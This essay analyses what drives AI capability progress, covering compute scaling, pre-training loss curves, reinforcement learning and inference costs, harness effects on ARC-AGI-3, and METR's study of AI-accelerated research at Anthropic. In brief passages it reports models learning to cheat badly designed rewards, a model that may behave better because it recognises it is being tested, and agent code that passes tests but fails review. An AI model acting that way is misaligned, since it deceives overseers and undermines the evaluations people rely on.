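Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed even more to progress from 2012 to 2023 than better algorithms did. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow, but not to plateau, if training runs stopped growing. Suppose capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that each year physical compute per run grows fourfold and efficiency improves threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. If runs were capped, only the threefold gain would remain, and capability would rise at 44% of its earlier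 pace. With a sixfold efficiency gain, it would rise at 56%. The ECI's recent rise of 14 points a year would therefore fall to between six and eight. The true loss might be smaller, since part of the ECI's rise came from post-training.

This calculation assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. The trend found by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the period's main innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that others from the literature would multiply that gain by less than ten. The total is therefore below 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

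The team then compared architectures at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed the older LSTM by more as runs got larger. Once the team allowed for this, it could explain a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

An efficiency gain depends on scale when the old and new methods have different exponents in their scaling laws. If loss above the floor falls with training compute C as C^(−0.05) under the old method and C^(−0.06) under the new one, the compute saving grows in proportion to C^0.2. Every hundredfold increase in the size of the run then multiplies the saving by 2.5. Some of the algorithmic progress in the historical record therefore came from larger runs. Under a cap on run size, developers would keep the saving they already had, but it would stop growing.

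Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but thinks it has little effect on the figures that AI companies use. He guesses that they measure efficiency every few months. Run sizes change little in that time, so scale adds little to the measured gain. He wants the companies to publish the data that would test his guess. Even if he is right, his argument does not apply to estimates that cover a decade of rapidly growing runs.

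Finding new methods also takes compute, especially if their benefits appear only in large runs. Efficiency would therefore probably improve more slowly if total compute were frozen.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, includes a prediction by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

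The figure covers post-training as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Because McCandlish gave an upper limit for a group of models, outsiders cannot work out a yearly efficiency gain from it. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, so other companies may need larger runs for the same result.

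With those reservations, the disclosure supports the view that capabilities can keep rising under a cap on the compute used in any single training run. It does not show what would happen if total compute were frozen, because Anthropic was free to spend as much as it could afford on experiments.

### OpenAI's pre-training curve

Two weeks earlier, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is measured as log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.732 for an unreleased model of November 2026, so the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 48%.

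机器之心 reports many of the values alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

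This is strong evidence against the claim that pre-training could bring no further gains, which looked plausible while the curve was nearly flat. The curve plots loss against time, not compute, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from efficiency. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research.

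gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation than a lasting change of pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the spare compute it had built up. On that account, part of the drop was a one-off recovery.

Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Its models' loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.036 in the next 19 months, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The loss therefore fell only about a quarter faster in the second period, or about 70% faster if that period ends with an unreleased model from November instead. Anthropic tests on different text, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but neither increase is close to a sevenfold acceleration.

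The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI used a small set of held-out data from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

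### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and new abilities have tended to appear as it fell. OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematical results at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the 2026 pace continued from the November model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

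Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different test data, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near that floor, perplexity would fall more slowly even if each small drop brought a larger gain in ability, so a flattening loss curve would not prove that capabilities had plateaued.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures but objects to using loss as the main limit. Loss does not measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Developers could also make their loss look worse, for instance by changing how they end a training run. This would have almost no commercial cost because customers do not pay for low loss.

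Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models with similar post-training, the larger ones behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

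## How a trained model is improved without retraining it at larger scale

After pre-training, a developer can keep improving a model with reinforcement learning, more inference compute per answer, or a better scaffold. All of these methods have produced large gains since 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will soon cost too much to scale much further.

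### Learning from answers that a program can check

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs a stock of problems and a program that can grade the answers. In simplified form, one round of GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16. Its choice of each token is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The program grades each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the code against a set of tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.
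3. The training software compares each grade with the group's average. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below it.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

Over many rounds, the model learns habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or dropping an approach that has failed. People don't have to write out examples of reasoning for it to copy.

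If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every grade equals the average and the model learns nothing from the round. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Ord, makes the similar point that a pass-or-fail grade carries limited information. It carries one bit at most, when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.29 bits when the model succeeds 5% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new problems that are hard but not impossible for the current model.

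Code and mathematics suit this method because a program can grade millions of attempts quickly and at little expense, whereas no program can reliably grade a short story. As expected, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that reasoning models far outperformed earlier ones on competition mathematics but did barely better on a test of creative fiction or on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in the comparison showed essentially no gain. However, most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so that share probably understates how much real work reasoning training doesn't improve. Models also did worse than people on METR's judgment-heavy tasks, which is consistent with this.

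Ease of checking is not a complete explanation. Epoch AI notes that several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

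Developers used to spend little on post-training, typically about a hundredth of what they spent on pre-training. New reinforcement learning methods that appeared around September 2024 made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. These sums are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.

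OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors. Epoch analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

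The comparison is good evidence that a better model does not always need a larger final training run. It is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning alone contributed, because OpenAI presumably improved its data and pre-training methods in the same months. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

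Larger pre-training runs still improved models at the time of GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to get the same gain. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, scored at least as well as that estimate predicted.

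Epoch AI expected this advantage to be temporary because post-training compute was growing fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months. It expected post-training to make up a large part of the budget soon, and GPT-6 would then probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large-scale work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which fits that forecast but does not confirm it.

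### More computation for each answer

A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and every token it has written becomes input for the next. A longer chain of reasoning therefore gives it more sequential steps, each of which can build on earlier ones. Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that using 100 times as many reasoning tokens commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to about 80%. Within that range, each tenfold increase adds 30 percentage points and each doubling adds about nine.

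A developer can also have the model make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of being right, then k = 50 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of including at least one right answer. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random.

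| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 100% (no real check) | 5% |

Extra attempts cannot make up for a poor checker. If 5% of a model's attempts are right and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, the chance of submitting a right answer never exceeds about 72%, however many attempts the model makes. Extra attempts therefore help most in the same fields as reinforcement learning does, where tests or formal proofs make checking reliable. Without a reliable checker, a system can submit the answer that comes up most often, but with only 5% of attempts right, this works only if the wrong answers vary so much that none comes up more often than the right one.

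The gain from repeated attempts also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each problem would raise the share it solves only to 10%.

Longer reasoning and repeated guessing are hard to tell apart from the outside, because both can produce a nearly straight line when scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's published results for o1, its first reasoning model, though it speculates that o1 did better than repeated guessing would have.

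### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A better scaffold can improve results without changing the model, sometimes at lower cost. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

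| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score and approximate cost) | Provider Adapter (score and approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when the effort is the same. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the Provider Adapter still beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses.

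OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn, and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

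These results show that a low score in one scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but not that better software could add 37 points to Astra's performance elsewhere. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and the Provider Adapter restored the conditions of that training, so another change of scaffold might help much less. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so people who use those products had most of the benefit before ARC Prize measured it.

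The gap also doesn't show how far Astra improved on earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. It also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. Astra's score in PRO-LONG reflects both the model and its tools, and the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools.

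### Expressing the gains as training compute

To compare such different techniques, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance with the technique added. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to perform equally well without it:

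compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model of about six billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Tool use therefore improved its results on those tests more than training with 20 times the compute would have. It barely improved translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

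| Technique | Gain on selected benchmarks | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| Rating 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 |

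Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above five, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Much of the remaining cost is inference compute, which the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold does not count. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* discusses this mismatch.

Davidson and colleagues took results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Many of their figures are lower limits on a technique's gain on the test where it helped most. They found that step-by-step prompting helped newer models less. The gains from different techniques cannot simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

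Epoch AI later applied the same idea to reasoning models. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models, but the reasoning models also wrote much longer answers. Epoch roughly estimated that half the improvement came from the training and half from the extra length.

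### Ord's case against relying on these gains

Ord thinks that split gives the training too much credit. His October 2025 paper, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, reanalysed Epoch's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the model he assumes it came from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, and estimated what it would have scored with as many tokens as the older model used.

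| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

How the improvement is divided between training and longer reasoning is partly arbitrary, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. But a company pays for training once, while it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

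Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In pre-training, a model can learn something from every token, perhaps three bits by the later stages. In reinforcement learning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail grade, or a million on tasks that take a person hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay concludes that, on those longer tasks, a given amount of compute yields about a millionth as much information as in pre-training. Ord suspects that this makes progress narrower, with strong gains in whatever companies train for and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. He acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could supply more information, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web page.

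Ord's main evidence on scaling is a pair of charts OpenAI published for o1. When inference compute grew 100-fold, the score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When reinforcement learning compute grew 100-fold, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord reckons that because the second slope is half the first, reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. By the same estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning compute raises the score about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens.

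That was a good return on compute while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. The table shows how each tenfold increase changes total compute, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

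Judging by a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and in November Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pre-training, the usual step between numbered GPT models, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4's scale, that would use five years of the world's electricity. Longer reasoning would then be the main remaining way to get better results from more compute.

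METR's tests already show how much that reasoning costs. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) divides the cost of each agent's work by the time a person would take. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest, but $350 on tasks at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls the evidence moderate because the data cover few models and may overstate OpenAI's prices.

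In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he still allows for perhaps another 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning and predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

### How quickly the cost of a given ability falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks it previously could not do, however long it reasoned, but that these tasks tend to need long outputs too.

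Epoch mainly objects that Ord looked at models when they were new. After a model's release, the cost of reaching the same level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, as developers train smaller models to do the same work, teach them to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold per year.

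Epoch AI is also cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from slopes estimated from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Better algorithms could change those slopes. In one study, at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI improved as much on the method behind o1, reinforcement learning would need only 100 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, and Ord would estimate that further progress requires far less compute.

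The fall in costs might not last. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size cannot be good general agents, and that small distilled models do better on benchmarks than in practice. Prices are also an imperfect guide to cost. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices fell much less for openly licensed models than for the market as a whole, so some of the decline may reflect competition rather than efficiency. Prices at the frontier may even rise for a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that heavy demand from agents will make the best models more expensive while cheaper ones catch up.

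If costs keep falling at close to this rate, the expense of long reasoning will delay the use of new abilities but not prevent it. Suppose that when an agent first becomes able to do a job, it costs $50,000, and a person would do the same job for $5,000. The agent would match the person's price after one year if its cost fell tenfold per year, or after about 17 months if it fell fivefold per year. Ord expects the delay to grow, but that would happen only if each new ability started out more expensive, relative to human work, than the last.

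Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rising cost per task is not by itself a sign of trouble, because a person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. Progress becomes unsustainable when it depends on spending a growing fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. The paper tentatively suggests that most gains in 2025 did not depend on this, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. Ord's hourly figures, which measure cost against human time, suggest the opposite, although they cover only models up to GPT-5.

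One of Ord's premises was that pre-training had stalled, which left longer reasoning as the only affordable way to use more compute. That premise now looks weaker, because OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 suggest that pre-training is producing large gains again, though Ord doubts the shape of that curve. His forecast of a slowdown is for 2027 and later, so the rapid growth of 2026 is not evidence against it. METR could test his argument directly by publishing the cost of each new model's runs. If that cost has been doubling faster than the time horizon, part of the measured progress has come from spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate.

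## How AI systems speed up AI research

AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces better algorithms, post-training methods and scaffolds. An agent can write the code for an experiment, start a small training run, read the results and propose a change. If the change works, the developer uses it to train a better model, which does more of the next round of research.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of model research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. Whether this loop of AI helping to build better AI strengthens or weakens depends on how quickly AI help grows compared with the difficulty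 of finding further improvements.

### A growth model of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard equation for innovation:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the state of the software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency. A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2. E is research effort, including people, AI agents and the chips they use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.5, for example, four times the effort only doubles the speed of improvement, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder the next improvement becomes as the software gets better.

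Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ × A^(−β). If effort stays constant and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern and needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, as in these examples, where the first doubling takes a year:

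| Doubling | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, A would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so λ and β must change at some point.

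The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is also generous, because better software supplies more research labour but no more chips. If labour and chips each count for half of research effort, doubling labour alone multiplies E by only √2, and E rises as A^0.5. If E rises as A^s, growth accelerates only when λs is greater than β. With s = 0.5, the loop with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 fades, because λs is only 0.35.

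A fading loop can still make progress much faster while companies keep adding chips and staff. If those outside inputs grow at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at:

g = λn / (β − λs)

Without AI help, s is zero and the long-run growth rate is λn/β. If λs is half of β, the growth rate doubles, even though the loop has only half the strength it needs to accelerate on its own. A developer whose progress has doubled in speed may therefore still depend on a growing supply of chips.

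### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside study of this loop on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

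The Anthropic data that METR saw, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents
- the amount of code that staff merged
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI did autonomously

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

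METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means the company made about as much benchmark progress in the year after October 2025 as in the previous two years. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

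METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. It calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the guess means 80% of the added speed, then without AI help Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

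Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a full version might not have settled the matter. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

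### Whether the pace really doubled

Across the alternative analyses METR tried, the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

METR's figure also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos generation and otherwise kept its old pace.

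The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations possible. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison between companies but not the estimate of Anthropic's own acceleration.

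METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. The arrival of reasoning models is one reason to take this seriously. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, and Anthropic released its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's pace doubled at that point and then stayed constant, the average pace over the baseline period would be about 1.4 times the original one, and the pace after October 2025 would be about 1.4 times that average, even with no help from AI research agents. A one-off jump in scores when Anthropic switched to reasoning models would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the growth rate measured over the baseline period. The public data do not show which effect was larger.

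METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may differ. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a benchmark index can still rise faster than usefulness. METR also cites evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world impact.

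These doubts make a precise doubling hard to defend. Some acceleration is easier to accept, partly because METR's team, as Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a substantial one.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

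In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet thought it had made them faster. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's sample size and to the framing and lack of detail of its questions.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on whether the question asked about speed or value. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

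Output data avoid the problem of self-report but have other problems. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simplified version of the reasoning, research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful for code written by AI, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

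A company's progress also speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity does. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Those numbers fit a rule in which progress rises with productivity to the power of 0.3. Under that rule, Kwa's doubling of researcher output would make progress 1.23 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a tenfold gain in productivity. The 12-fold gain reported in Anthropic's polls would be just enough. METR's estimate and the staff's reports are therefore compatible only if the staff's figure is nearly right, and people tend to exaggerate such figures.

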